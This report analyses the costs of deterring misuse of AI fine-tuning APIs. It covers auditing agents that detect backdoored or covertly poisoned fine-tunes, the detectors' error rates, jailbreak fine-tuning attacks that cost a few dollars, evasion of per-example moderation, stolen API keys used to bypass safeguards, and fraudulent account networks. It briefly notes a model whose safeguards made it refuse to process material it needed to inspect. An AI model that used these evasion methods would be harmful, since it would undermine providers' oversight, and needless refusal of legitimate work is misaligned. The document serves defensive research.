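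## Experiments on AI services: what checks catch and what attacks cost

The detection and false positive rates in the calculations for block charges and deposits came from the auditing agent that Egler and colleagues described in October 2025. Their experiment is the most direct test of both rates for fine-tuning, but its results, especially the 1% false positive rate, are less certain than those calculations imply.

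### How the auditing agent works

The agent is a general chat model, Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to investigate a finished fine-tuning job. It can read single training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, and ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question. It can also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to anything suspicious in the data, and write short programs. It then writes a report and gives a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider blocks every job that scores at or above a cutoff it has chosen.

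The adapted test matters because some harmful models behave well until someone questions them in a particular way. Several of the malicious models looked fairly safe on the standard test. An auditor that has read the training data has a better idea of what to ask.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight reproduced attacks from earlier research, including hidden triggers, coded text, and a little harmful material among many ordinary examples. They trained the other five on harmless data: general instructions, chat answers rated for helpfulness, text about proteins and disease, Kashmiri text, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, making more than 1,400 audits.

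All 13 models had already passed OpenAI's checks, so the detection rates apply to attacks that those checks miss. A provider's overall detection rate would be higher, because its existing checks also stop cruder attacks.

### What the agent caught

The table gives the share of audits of malicious models that the agent flagged, at three false positive rates.

| What the auditor could do | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
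|---|---|---|---|
| Run the standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, with several agents | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Use every tool except programs | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| Use every tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The 56.2% detection rate comes from an agent with every tool and a cutoff of 9. It flagged 90 of 160 audits of malicious models and 1 of 100 audits of harmless ones. It caught each of the eight attacks at least once, but had the most trouble with one whose training data contained no visible sign of harm.

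In the multi-agent version, ten agents audit the same job separately. Another agent then reads their findings, investigates further and gives the final score. Using only the training data and the two models, this version caught 49.4% of attacks without flagging any harmless models. A single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%. Having another agent settle disagreements between the separate audits seems to remove many of the false alarms.

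An agent that could only read the data did better than one that could also question the models, because questioning raised the scores of some harmless models too. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model. A provider that charges for blocked jobs could therefore find grounds to charge a larger number of honest customers by questioning their models more thoroughly.

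The agent's written report would be useful in a dispute over a charge. The agent often explained what an attack was meant to do and quoted the model's answers as evidence, which gives a customer far more to contest than the name of a failed category.

Egler and colleagues also ran the attack datasets through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which judges one piece of text at a time. It flagged nothing in most of them, but it flagged 10.75% of the examples in the harmless set of rated chat answers. When they mixed a small amount of harmful data into examples from that set, the tool flagged only harmless examples. In *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) also found that screening examples one at a time is insufficient, because harmless-looking data can teach a model harmful behavior.

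### How far five harmless models can support a 1% rate

The 1% false positive rate is based on one audit. Allowing no false positives would raise the cutoff from 9 to 10 and lower the detection rate of the agent with every tool from 56.2% to 6.2%. Removing its ability to run programs cuts detection to 4.2% at the 1% false positive rate but barely changes it at the 5% rate. A few unusually high scores for harmless models can cause changes this large. The test is stronger evidence for the agent catching around half of such attacks than for it wrongly flagging only 1% of honest jobs.

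The 100 audits of harmless models produced one false alarm. If the audits had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate would be about 0.03% to 5.4%. But they covered only five models, so they were not independent, and the uncertainty is larger. Suppose the agent always flags some honest datasets and always clears the rest. Even if it flagged 45% of all honest datasets, a random sample of five would have a 5% chance of containing none that it flags. To rule out a false-alarm rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a provider would have to audit about 300 different honest jobs without a false alarm.

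The choice of datasets may push the error in the other direction. Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases, such as the Kashmiri text and the insecure code, and ordinary customers' data may be easier to clear. But they also set the cutoff using the same audits they used to measure the error rates, which tends to make a detector look more accurate than it is.

This uncertainty affects how fair a block charge would be. If the false positive rate is 5% and the detection rate stays the same, the ratio of an attacker's block charges to an honest customer's falls from 127 to about 24.

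Much stronger models than Claude Sonnet 4 are now available, and one of them might do better, but there is no known repeat of the test. Stronger models also aren't always usable for this work. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet over the more capable Claude Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to process some of the material it needed to inspect.

### What an attack costs and what an audit costs

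Published attacks on hosted models have stayed cheap since October 2023, when Qi and colleagues spent less than $0.20 on one. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports an attack that cost about $85 and produced a version of GPT-4o that complied with 57% of harmful requests. OpenAI awarded a bug bounty for it. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (May 2026) reports a several-fold rise in compliance for about $1.70 on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

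These sums cover training fees but not the researchers' time or failed attempts. Even so, if a service charged $1.70 a job and did not refund blocked jobs, an attacker whose jobs the checks blocked 56.2% of the time would lose only about $2 on average before succeeding.

An audit by an agent that only reads the data and questions the models costs about $1 and takes several minutes, according to Egler and colleagues. That is less than 1% of their average training price of $120, but this kind of audit caught 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. They give no price for the version that caught 56.2%, saying only that extra tools make an audit longer and more expensive. The version with several agents starts with ten of the $1 audits, so it must cost more than $10, or at least 8% of the average training price.

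Suppose a provider uses the version with several agents on 10,000 jobs a month, of which 100 are malicious. It would spend at least $100,000 to catch about 49 attacks, or around $2,000 per attack caught. If only 10 were malicious, each attack caught would cost about $20,000. The provider could recover the money by adding $10 to the price of every job. A customer with a $5,000 job would hardly notice, but the smallest jobs would cost many times as much as they do now.

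### Detectors since 2025

Newer detectors use the provider's access to the model's internals. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe in plain words what it has learned. They tested it on nine models with covert harmful training, of a kind Egler and colleagues had also used. In each test, software condensed the model's answers into five guesses about its hidden behavior. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of tests, and seven of the nine models had at least one such success.

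The 57.8% is close to Egler and colleagues' 56.2%, but it has no accompanying false positive rate measured on honest customers' models. Shenoy and colleagues say the false positive rate is high, because the add-on tends to report nonexistent behaviors when a model has none of those the add-on learned to report. A provider could use it to decide which jobs to examine more closely, but not to decide whom to charge. The add-on costs little to apply, but making it required training about 600 models to have known behaviors. It also works on versions of a single base model, so a provider would probably have to repeat much of that work for each new model it offered.

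In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) ran 10 to 30 prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and compared its internal states, without generating any text. When 1% of the training examples contained harmful medical advice, the method separated contaminated models from clean ones almost perfectly. A method that looked for harm in the models' answers found nothing until the share of harmful examples reached 7.5%.

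The four models in that experiment had only 0.5 to 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far fewer than the models companies usually pay to fine-tune. The check performed noticeably worse on one of them. The test for false alarms on harmless training used a change of persona and random text, but not general instruction data, which did the most damage in Cao and colleagues' experiment and is much closer to what real customers submit.

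Parekh also reduced the share of harmful answers from 70% to 10% by suppressing a few features of the model's internal state, without making its text less fluent. If this worked on large models, a provider could repair an honest customer's model instead of blocking it, and would not have to decide whether to charge the customer.

*Localize-and-Detect* (October 2026) compares a fine-tuned model's answers with the original's over a list of possible tasks, without access to the model's internal states. It picked out the right task in a little over half of the poisoned models, but it fails on most of them when the attacker's target task isn't on the list. The paper notes that the effects of harmless fine-tuning are hard to tell from those of poisoning, which was also a problem for Egler and colleagues' agent.

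### Making suspicious customers compute more

Before anyone built these detectors, researchers had tried to make attacks on other AI services require more computation. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) tried to stop people from copying a hosted image classifier by training another model on its answers. They made users solve a hashcash puzzle before seeing each answer, and the puzzles got harder for accounts whose queries revealed more about the model.

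The provider measures what a query reveals by training up to 250 separate models on its own data and having them vote on the answer. A query counts for more when the votes are split. The provider adds up the total for each account and compares it with the total expected from a normal customer after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve a puzzle grows exponentially with the gap between the two totals.

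The table shows the results for a classifier of handwritten digits.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | Not applicable |
| Attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 98.7% |
| Attacker with computer-generated images | 2 million | 4 hours | 3.2 days | 95.2% |
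| Attacker with realistic digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 99.5% |

Honest customers waited 14% longer, while an attacker with unrelated photographs needed almost 290 times as long. On two harder sets of images, honest customers waited 3% and 23% longer, and the same kind of attacker needed about 40 and 160 times as long.

But the attacker who used realistic digits made the best copy and had to do no more puzzle work than an honest customer, because the puzzles penalize unusual queries and this attacker's were not unusual. A block charge has the same weakness against training data that looks ordinary.

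The large multiples also make the deterrent look stronger than it is. Even after a 290-fold increase, the attacker needed less than six hours on one computer, which costs very little. That would give little protection to a company that spent a fortune on its model, though a bigger model would take more queries to copy and the puzzles would get harder as the queries added up.

An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts so that none builds up a large total. Dziedzic and colleagues replied that the attacker would still have to solve puzzles on every account, and that the provider could set the puzzle difficulty for each query separately instead of using a running total. They left that version for future work.

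Later the same year, a team with several of the same members studied services that turn an image into a list of numbers for customers to use in their own tasks (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022, *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction*). They found a more basic difficulty, which is that almost any query to such a service might be legitimate, so the provider has no normal customer to compare with. They concluded that a small puzzle on every query could prevent floods of requests, but that matching its difficulty to the user's behavior would be hard. Fine-tuning customers are at least as varied, so a provider that charged more for unusual datasets would also charge legitimate customers more, such as those training a model on Kashmiri text.

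### Linking an attacker's attempts

Some attacks on image classifiers require thousands of nearly identical queries. The attacker makes small changes to a picture and checks the classifier's answers, looking for a version that seems unchanged to people but that the classifier mislabels. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed storing each account's recent queries, comparing every new query with the 50 most similar, and closing the account if they are too close together. The attacker then has to open another account to continue, so the number of alarms before the attack succeeds is the number of accounts it uses up.

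Ordinary attacks set off at least 288 alarms for each success. The most effective attack designed to avoid detection still set off 97 and succeeded 76% of the time. At $5 per account, the price in the earlier example of cheap accounts, 97 accounts would cost $485.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the time and money an attacker would need to use one account without ever setting off an alarm. If the provider stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait that long 97 times, which takes more than a year. If the provider instead stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the incriminating ones by sending 10,000 others each time. At Google's price of $1.50 per thousand queries, this would cost about $1,500, compared with $20 when the provider isn't monitoring queries. Storage would cost the provider at most 14 cents per user per month.

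An attacker who can buy accounts for $5 each would spend $485 on 97 new ones rather than pay $1,500 or wait a year. The defense therefore adds about $485 to the cost of an attack.

Honest users could lose accounts too. Chen and colleagues set the alarm to flag 0.1% of a varied stream of ordinary images. If that rate held for an honest customer who sent about 13,400 queries, as many as the best attack used, they would set off about 13 alarms, so a heavy user would almost certainly be flagged sooner or later. Chen and colleagues say a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

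*Blacklight* (2020) later showed that the original detector catches only a small share of the queries in an attack and is vulnerable to a persistent attacker with many accounts. Blacklight compares each query with those from all users, so splitting an attack between accounts no longer hides it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, found that attackers who adapted to the defense succeeded 78% of the time against Blacklight and 88% against a similar system. Their own defense, which examines the pattern of a whole series of queries, cut the success rate to about 4%. They assumed that changing accounts costs an attacker almost nothing, whereas Chen and colleagues had relied on it costing something.

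Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, addressed the false alarms that can occur when harmless queries are very similar, such as successive frames from a security camera. They added a test of whether each query seems to depend on the answers to earlier ones, as an attacker's queries do. In their experiments, it caught up to 100% of attacks with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for earlier systems.

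The same idea has been useful against people who copy models. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a defense that forced an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model.

A fine-tuning provider could compare each new dataset with those it had recently blocked, whichever account they came from. This would expose someone who submits fifty versions of one dataset under different names. It would do less against an attacker who needs only two or three attempts, since there would be few earlier versions to compare. It would also flag honest customers who correct and resubmit a rejected dataset. Lee, Fang and Chang's extra test wouldn't distinguish these customers from attackers, because in both cases the second version depends on the first rejection.

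## Field evidence from spam, fake accounts and stolen credentials

The earlier example assumes that the attacker gains $10,000 from a fine-tuned model, opens new accounts for $5 each and pays their own bills. Nobody is known to have measured any of these things for people who misuse fine-tuning services, but researchers have measured what spammers earn, bought fake accounts in bulk, and observed what illegal traders did when banks cut them off.

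### What spam earned

In 2008, researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to lead to a copy of the online pharmacy being advertised. The copy worked until checkout, where it returned an error, and the researchers counted everyone who got that far as a sale. They added no spam, since Storm would have sent the messages anyway.

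Over 26 days, the machines sent about 350 million of these messages, and roughly a quarter reached a mail server. The site received 10,522 visits from real users, 28 of whom tried to place orders, totaling $2,731.88. The researchers estimated that they saw about 1.5% of the network, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have brought in around $7,000 a day.

Laurie and Clayton's email calculation assumed that 0.003% of messages lead to a sale. At that rate, Storm's pharmacy spam would have made more than 10,000 sales, but it made 28. It earned only about 0.0008 cents per message, less than a sixth of the lowest rate in the calculation. A spammer who bought computers and needed to earn $2 a day from each would therefore have to send about 254,000 messages a day per computer, which a puzzle lasting a third of a second would have made impossible. But Storm ran on other people's computers, so its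 operators did not have to cover that cost.

The margins were still thin. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million messages, so sending 350 million would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what the orders were worth. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners were running the pharmacy campaign themselves, and that even a modest new cost might hurt them. The researchers also warned against applying this campaign's sales rate to other spam.

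### Cutting off the money

Most spammers earned a commission, typically 40% of each drug sale, from "affiliate programs" that ran the advertised shops' websites, shipped the goods and took the card payments. In 2010, researchers attempted 120 purchases from shops advertised by spam and found that three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. A seller could replace a lost web address for about a dollar, but a new bank relationship took days or weeks to arrange.

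Card networks and brand owners soon began to act on this weakness. In June 2011, Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and sellers of counterfeit goods, and that autumn brand owners expanded a system for reporting individual merchant accounts. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked 40 affiliate programs over two years by placing orders and recording which bank took the money. They knew which accounts had drawn complaints, so they could compare how sellers responded to losing those accounts with how they responded to losing others.

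| What happened after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Seller moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. But the last row is nearly the same for both groups, because most sellers found another bank. PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy program, lost two accounts after complaints in November 2011. It opened two more at the same banks, lost those after more complaints, and then opened two in China.

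Sellers of counterfeit software did worse than pharmacies after a complaint. No further order succeeded for 6 of 16 software accounts (38%), compared with 4 of 32 pharmacy accounts (13%). The samples are small and the complaints were not randomly assigned, but messages from the sellers support the same conclusion. One program told its spammers in late November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum participant reported that all the software programs had closed.

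McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. The software company behind the complaints went after every program and every new account it opened, so even banks that specialized in risky customers had no reason to accept these programs. The pharmacy complaints were less thorough, and pharmacies made more money and were better organized. A fine-tuning provider that closes an account but lets its owner open another the next day is being no more thorough than the pharmacy campaign.

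The banks' rules made changing banks expensive. Card payments can be disputed months later, so a bank that accepts a high-risk merchant commonly holds back 10% of its revenue for 90 to 180 days. The bank can use that money to pay fines and refunds if the merchant breaks the rules, and a large program could lose more than $1 million when it left a bank.

The holdback is the closest real example of the deposits that economists proposed for email, except that merchants build it up from sales and so don't need thousands of dollars before they start. But it didn't drive the pharmacies out of business, and those that survived seem to have treated it as a cost of trading.

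Sellers also learned to spot the people investigating them. An investigator had to place a test order to find out which bank a shop used. At some point, 14 pharmacy programs had phoned customers to confirm an order before taking payment. According to a talk by McCoy (2016), payment processors for counterfeiters were by then sharing blacklists of suspected test buyers. The method still worked, but each complaint took more effort to prepare.

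### What a new account costs

A CAPTCHA, a puzzle in which a visitor types distorted letters to prove they are human, also puts a small price on opening an account. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied companies that employ people to solve these puzzles for others. They sent a puzzle to eight such services every five minutes for up to four months. Most services got 86% to 89% of their answers right, and the median answer took 14 seconds.

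The cheapest CAPTCHA-solving services charged $1 per thousand puzzles. The price was this low because wages had fallen rapidly, from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to between 50 and 75 cents in 2010, as employers moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Software was less of a threat. The researchers estimated that a $10,000 program that solved 30% of puzzles would have to make 65 million attempts before it became cheaper than hiring people. Websites usually changed their puzzles long before then. The cheapest available labor therefore set the price of getting past a CAPTCHA, and websites had little control over it.

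Motoyama and colleagues nevertheless thought CAPTCHAs were worthwhile. Using the Storm results, they put a spammer's revenue at about a thousandth of a cent per message. A solved puzzle costs a tenth of a cent, so a new email account has to send about 100 messages to recover that cost. If the email company closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money. A very small price can therefore deter abuse when the provider detects it quickly and each abusive act earns very little. The same price is unlikely to deter an attacker with $10,000 to gain from one fine-tuned model, since that sum would pay for ten million CAPTCHAs.

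Buying a ready-made account is easier than solving puzzles. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The sellers filled 70% of orders within a day. They also advertised accounts on other services, which the researchers did not have permission to test.

| Account | Price per account, 2012–13 |
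|---|---|
| Hotmail | $0.004 to $0.03 |
| Yahoo | $0.006 to $0.015 |
| Twitter | $0.01 to $0.20 (median $0.04) |
| Facebook, without phone verification | $0.10 |
| Facebook, phone-verified | $0.45 to $1.50 |
| Google, phone-verified | $0.03 to $0.50 |

Thomas and colleagues also developed a way to recognize these sellers' accounts at registration, and Twitter suspended 95% of the accounts it could attribute to them, several million in all. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended on delivery. Two weeks later, the share had dropped to 50%.

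The intervention raised the cost of each working account tenfold, even though asking prices didn't change. A buyer who paid 4 cents per account and found nine in ten unusable was paying 40 cents for each one that worked. Two weeks later, by the same calculation, the cost was 8 cents, twice the asking price. Some sellers promised to replace faulty accounts and so bore part of this cost themselves.

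### Phone numbers as a price

Phone verification, where a user has to enter a code sent to their phone, raised account prices more. Motoyama and colleagues cited what they called anecdotal evidence that Gmail accounts had sold for $8 per thousand, then became hard to find at any price once Google started demanding a phone number after suspicious sign-ups. In a later talk, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues said phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as ordinary ones.

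That advantage depended on phone numbers being scarce. For *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014), the same team bought 4,695 verified Google accounts over ten months and compared them with 300,000 others. Sellers relied heavily on free internet phone numbers instead of buying the SIM cards Google had expected people to need. Account prices fell by 30% to 40% before Google began to penalize the phone companies that sellers abused most often. Google could raise the cost again only by tracking where the numbers came from and treating some phone companies' customers with more suspicion.

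Verifying a fake account is still cheap. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks the price of doing so by text message on hundreds of platforms. The average was about 26 cents with an American number and 10 cents with a British one, but $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face stricter identity rules. An attacker who doesn't need a number from a particular country can use one from a cheaper country.

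The earlier example's price of $5 per account is therefore relatively high, at least for services that require only a phone number. With British numbers, the attacker in that example would spend about 23 cents on accounts. No measured price for phone verification is close to the $4,400 per account needed for deterrence, and a provider that accepted numbers only from countries where they are expensive would exclude honest customers everywhere else.

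### Charging people to join

Some platforms have charged newcomers, as economists suggested for communities where people can easily change names. In October 2023, X (formerly Twitter) began a trial in New Zealand and the Philippines that charged new users about $1 a year to post, reply or like. Reading posts remained free, and existing users paid nothing. X presented the fee as a way to reduce spam and automated accounts.

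X is not known to have published figures on how much spam the fee prevented or how many honest people decided not to join because of it. The same is true of the one-time $5 fee that Google introduced in 2010 for developers publishing Chrome extensions, also to discourage malicious accounts. Both fees show that a large platform can charge newcomers, but they are not evidence that charging them prevents abuse.

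In theory, $1 could make a big difference to a spammer. It is 25 times the median price of a Twitter account in 2013, and an account earning a thousandth of a cent per message would have to send 100,000 messages to recover it. Having to pay at all may matter as much as the amount, because a platform can notice when hundreds of accounts use the same card. Someone planning to misuse a fine-tuned model already expects to pay for training, so an extra dollar would not deter them, and a card requirement would matter only if they had to use their own card.

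### When someone else pays

Some people who misuse AI services charge their use to someone else's account. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it accused of stealing customers' API keys for its Azure OpenAI service. An API key identifies a paying customer to an online service, and anyone who has it can run up charges on that customer's account. According to Microsoft, the group used the keys to get past its safety measures and resold access to others, who made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the people it held responsible, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

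The case involved image generation, and there is no known public record of someone fine-tuning a model with a stolen key. If someone did, any block charge would go on the key owner's bill, as with any hijacked account. The provider can write off the charge once the customer proves the theft, but then nobody pays it.

When someone pays with a stolen card, the provider usually bears the loss. The cardholder disputes the payment, and the bank takes the money back from the provider in what is called a chargeback. McCoy and colleagues explain that the business also pays a fee for each chargeback, and that banks look more closely at businesses with many disputes. A provider that put a $7,800 block charge on a stolen card could therefore end up worse off than if it had charged nothing. Honest customers who think the provider blocked them unfairly could also try to dispute the charge.

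The size of the payment may still matter. In one study, researchers used 50 payment cards at online shops that thieves had apparently compromised, then watched for misuse over 11 months. Thieves tried to use 15 of the cards, at least 45 times in total, for amounts between $0.10 and $122.44. Egler and colleagues' fine-tuning jobs averaged $120 each, about the same as the largest attempt, so a stolen card might well cover the training. A $7,800 deposit is far larger than any charge the thieves tried.

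This gives deposits an advantage over billing later. A thief must get the whole deposit approved before submitting anything, and a payment that large is more likely to fail or to alert the cardholder. The study was small and the thieves may only have been testing the cards, so it doesn't show what a more ambitious thief could achieve. Taking deposits by bank transfer would reduce the provider's risk of chargebacks, but honest customers would wait longer to start.

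Neither a deposit nor a block charge does much to prevent the misuse of stolen keys. If the account's owner has already paid a deposit, the thief is risking the owner's money. The owner would probably notice a $7,800 charge sooner than a $120 one and cancel the key, but the provider could achieve the same by sending an alert whenever it blocks a job. The provider could also require a separate login to start a fine-tuning job, so that a key alone is not enough.

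The expected-cost formula has to change for attackers who use stolen keys or cards. They pay neither the block charge F nor the price of training, so both terms drop out. Their remaining cost is that of replacing a key or card each time the owner or the provider shuts one off. Better detection still helps because it uses up stolen credentials faster.

### Networks of accounts that copy models

Companies that copy AI models are a different problem because they may have plenty of money. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or about 670 each. Anthropic said that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, which made it harder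 to spot. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* recounts a similar allegation by OpenAI, that DeepSeek sent requests through third-party services that concealed where they came from.

Anthropic did not say whose money paid for the accounts. It may not have come from stolen cards, since services that resell access to a model can cover their expenses with ordinary payments from customers. In that case, the companies doing the copying would bear a price increase. But a $1 entry fee on 24,000 accounts comes to $24,000, and even a $120 fee comes to less than $3 million. A company that hopes to save much more than that on research and training would still pay.

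The disclosure is more informative about bans. Losing one account hardly affects a network of 20,000. To make bans expensive for such a network, a provider has to find linked accounts and close them all at once, as Twitter did, and keep doing it, as the software company did with the banks.

### Cheaper AI and larger returns

These prices matter only relative to what an attack earns, which AI may be increasing. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. High development costs have kept criminals focused on software with millions of users and on methods that work the same way on everyone, such as locking victims' files for ransom.

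A language model can change every part of the formula. It can make smaller targets worth attacking, and an attacker can use it to search each victim's computer for whatever that person would pay most to protect. Mistakes don't matter much to the attacker, who loses only about 10% of the income if 10% of attempts fail.

Carlini and colleagues tested part of this on half a million emails from employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its results were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The conventional search cost $1.50 and the language model search cost $60 to $100, so the extra expense was worthwhile if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. They expected the cost gap to close as prices fell. GPT-4o mini was already more precise than the original GPT-4 at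 a hundredth of the price.

A block charge would therefore have to rise with the attacker's gain, unless open-weight models improved just as quickly. If the gain in the example doubled, the average loss to an honest customer would also double, from $79 to $158 per completed job.

Stolen credentials may also become easier to find. A program that can pick passwords out of someone's email can probably pick out the keys to their AI accounts too. If that makes stolen keys cheaper, more attackers will be able to use a fine-tuning service at somebody else's expense, and fewer will pay a block charge themselves.

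## What blocked jobs cost honest customers

An honest customer whose job is blocked by mistake has to pay the block charge, while someone using a stolen key leaves it to the key's owner. Outsiders can't tell how often mistaken blocks would happen, because no provider appears to publish the share of fine-tuning jobs it blocks or the share of blocks it later reverses. Most of the public evidence comes from complaints on OpenAI's and Microsoft's support forums.

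### What customers report

In one of the more expensive cases, OpenAI flagged a $500 job for harassment in 2026. The customer, thomas11, had spent about $35,000 with OpenAI over the previous year and said the training data was for a specialized computer language and contained no negative words. According to thomas11, OpenAI had also wrongly flagged several earlier jobs, but thomas11 had ignored those mistakes because the jobs cost only $5 each. This time thomas11 demanded a refund, a working model or a free run. OpenAI's support chatbot said OpenAI had taken no money, but by then thomas11 had been trying to fine-tune for a week and was stuck at file validation. If other customers also ignore mistakes on $5 jobs, the forums will underrepresent false alarms on cheap jobs.

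Many customers who complain had screened their data first. One customer in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* removed the 17 examples out of 900 that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the rest. Customers in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* and *Moderation endpoint not sufficient to avoid blocked training files* had the same experience. OpenAI may have been right to reject these files, since a set of examples can teach a model harmful behavior even if each one looks harmless. But another customer had trained successfully on some examples that the public tool flagged, so the tool is a poor guide to what OpenAI will accept.

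Inconsistent results are stronger evidence of mistakes. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer ran two jobs at the same time on the same data, differing only in whether the instructions were labeled "system" or "developer". One finished and OpenAI blocked the other. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, the dataset that passed once and later failed contained requests to analyze data and plans for doing so. OpenAI made an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the fault was its own.

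A provider can also change its rules, so that a customer's job is blocked even though the customer has done nothing differently since the last successful one. Lin (2025), in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, describes a case in which Microsoft's service began rejecting a customer's images for containing CAPTCHAs. A Microsoft forum moderator thought that OpenAI had probably tightened its policy and advised removing the images.

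People who post about blocked jobs have a grievance, and readers can't inspect their data. Customers can also be mistaken about their own data. In *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, wguo6358 reported that OpenAI's checks wrongly flagged almost 80% of a set of images from industrial settings. Some of the images turned out to contain human faces, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. Another user in the thread reported about 100 false alarms in 22,000 images, or roughly 0.5%. An OpenAI employee confirmed in the thread that the checks sometimes block images by mistake, but gave no rate.

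### Losses that a refund leaves behind

A refund covers the price of training, but not the work of preparing the data. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, described cleaning a dataset that included dialogue from films and television. Microsoft then rejected it again for violence, without saying which rows were at fault. Cohen complained about the time and resources that went into cleaning, validating and running the job.

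Suppose an engineer who costs $75 an hour spends two days on a false alarm. That is $1,200 of labor, ten times the $120 average price of Egler and colleagues' jobs. A refund would cover only about 9% of the company's loss, and a $50 block charge would increase the loss by about 4%. Reducing false alarms would matter much more to such a company than the refund rule.

Customers spend some of this labor fixing data that didn't cause the failure. When OpenAI's model evaluation kept crashing, at least two customers in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* tried several different datasets before concluding that the fault was OpenAI's. After a similar failure in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, a customer asked for a record of what had gone wrong, but OpenAI's representative told them only about a fix.

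Delays can be worse than wasted work. The academic who started *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* was training a model to classify political speech. OpenAI's support team suggested removing the offending posts, but then the results would no longer have been comparable with those from other models. A public research benchmark also failed. The academic asked OpenAI to exempt the dataset and had heard nothing almost three weeks later. Another customer, who was working with election campaign emails, had waited a month for an answer from two OpenAI teams.

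Customers with blocked projects could also lose access to the service. OpenAI's cutoff for customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model took effect on July 2, 2026. A customer whose only project was still blocked would have had no fine-tuned model to use.

Even small losses can drive customers away. In *Sora 2 API charges money on failed run at 100% progress*, a customer lost $4 when a first attempt at using OpenAI's video service failed, and vowed not to try again without a refund. The failure was technical, and the customer may have relented, but newcomers who have paid and received nothing have little reason to persist.

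### Who would pay most often

A block charge would fall most often on customers whose legitimate work involves text that looks harmful. Companies that build abuse classifiers are the clearest example, because they need threatening text to train a classifier to recognize threats. One customer in the political-speech thread said OpenAI's checks made this kind of training "effectively impossible".

Microsoft blocked classifier data from Ayala's organization for violence, although it had already approved the organization to change the content filters on models the organization deployed. According to Microsoft's documentation, a customer's own filter settings don't affect the fine-tuning checks. If Microsoft had charged for blocked jobs, it could have fined the organization for data needed for a use Microsoft had already reviewed.

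Medical users face a similar risk. In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a healthcare worker reported that OpenAI had flagged several lines of a file based on scientific papers, some apparently for containing names. None of these complaints comes from a law firm, but case files about assault or abuse would contain the same kind of language that triggers the checks elsewhere. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's automated safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research and limit access during a review. AI safety researchers are even harder to distinguish from attackers because some deliberately train harmful models to test the checks.

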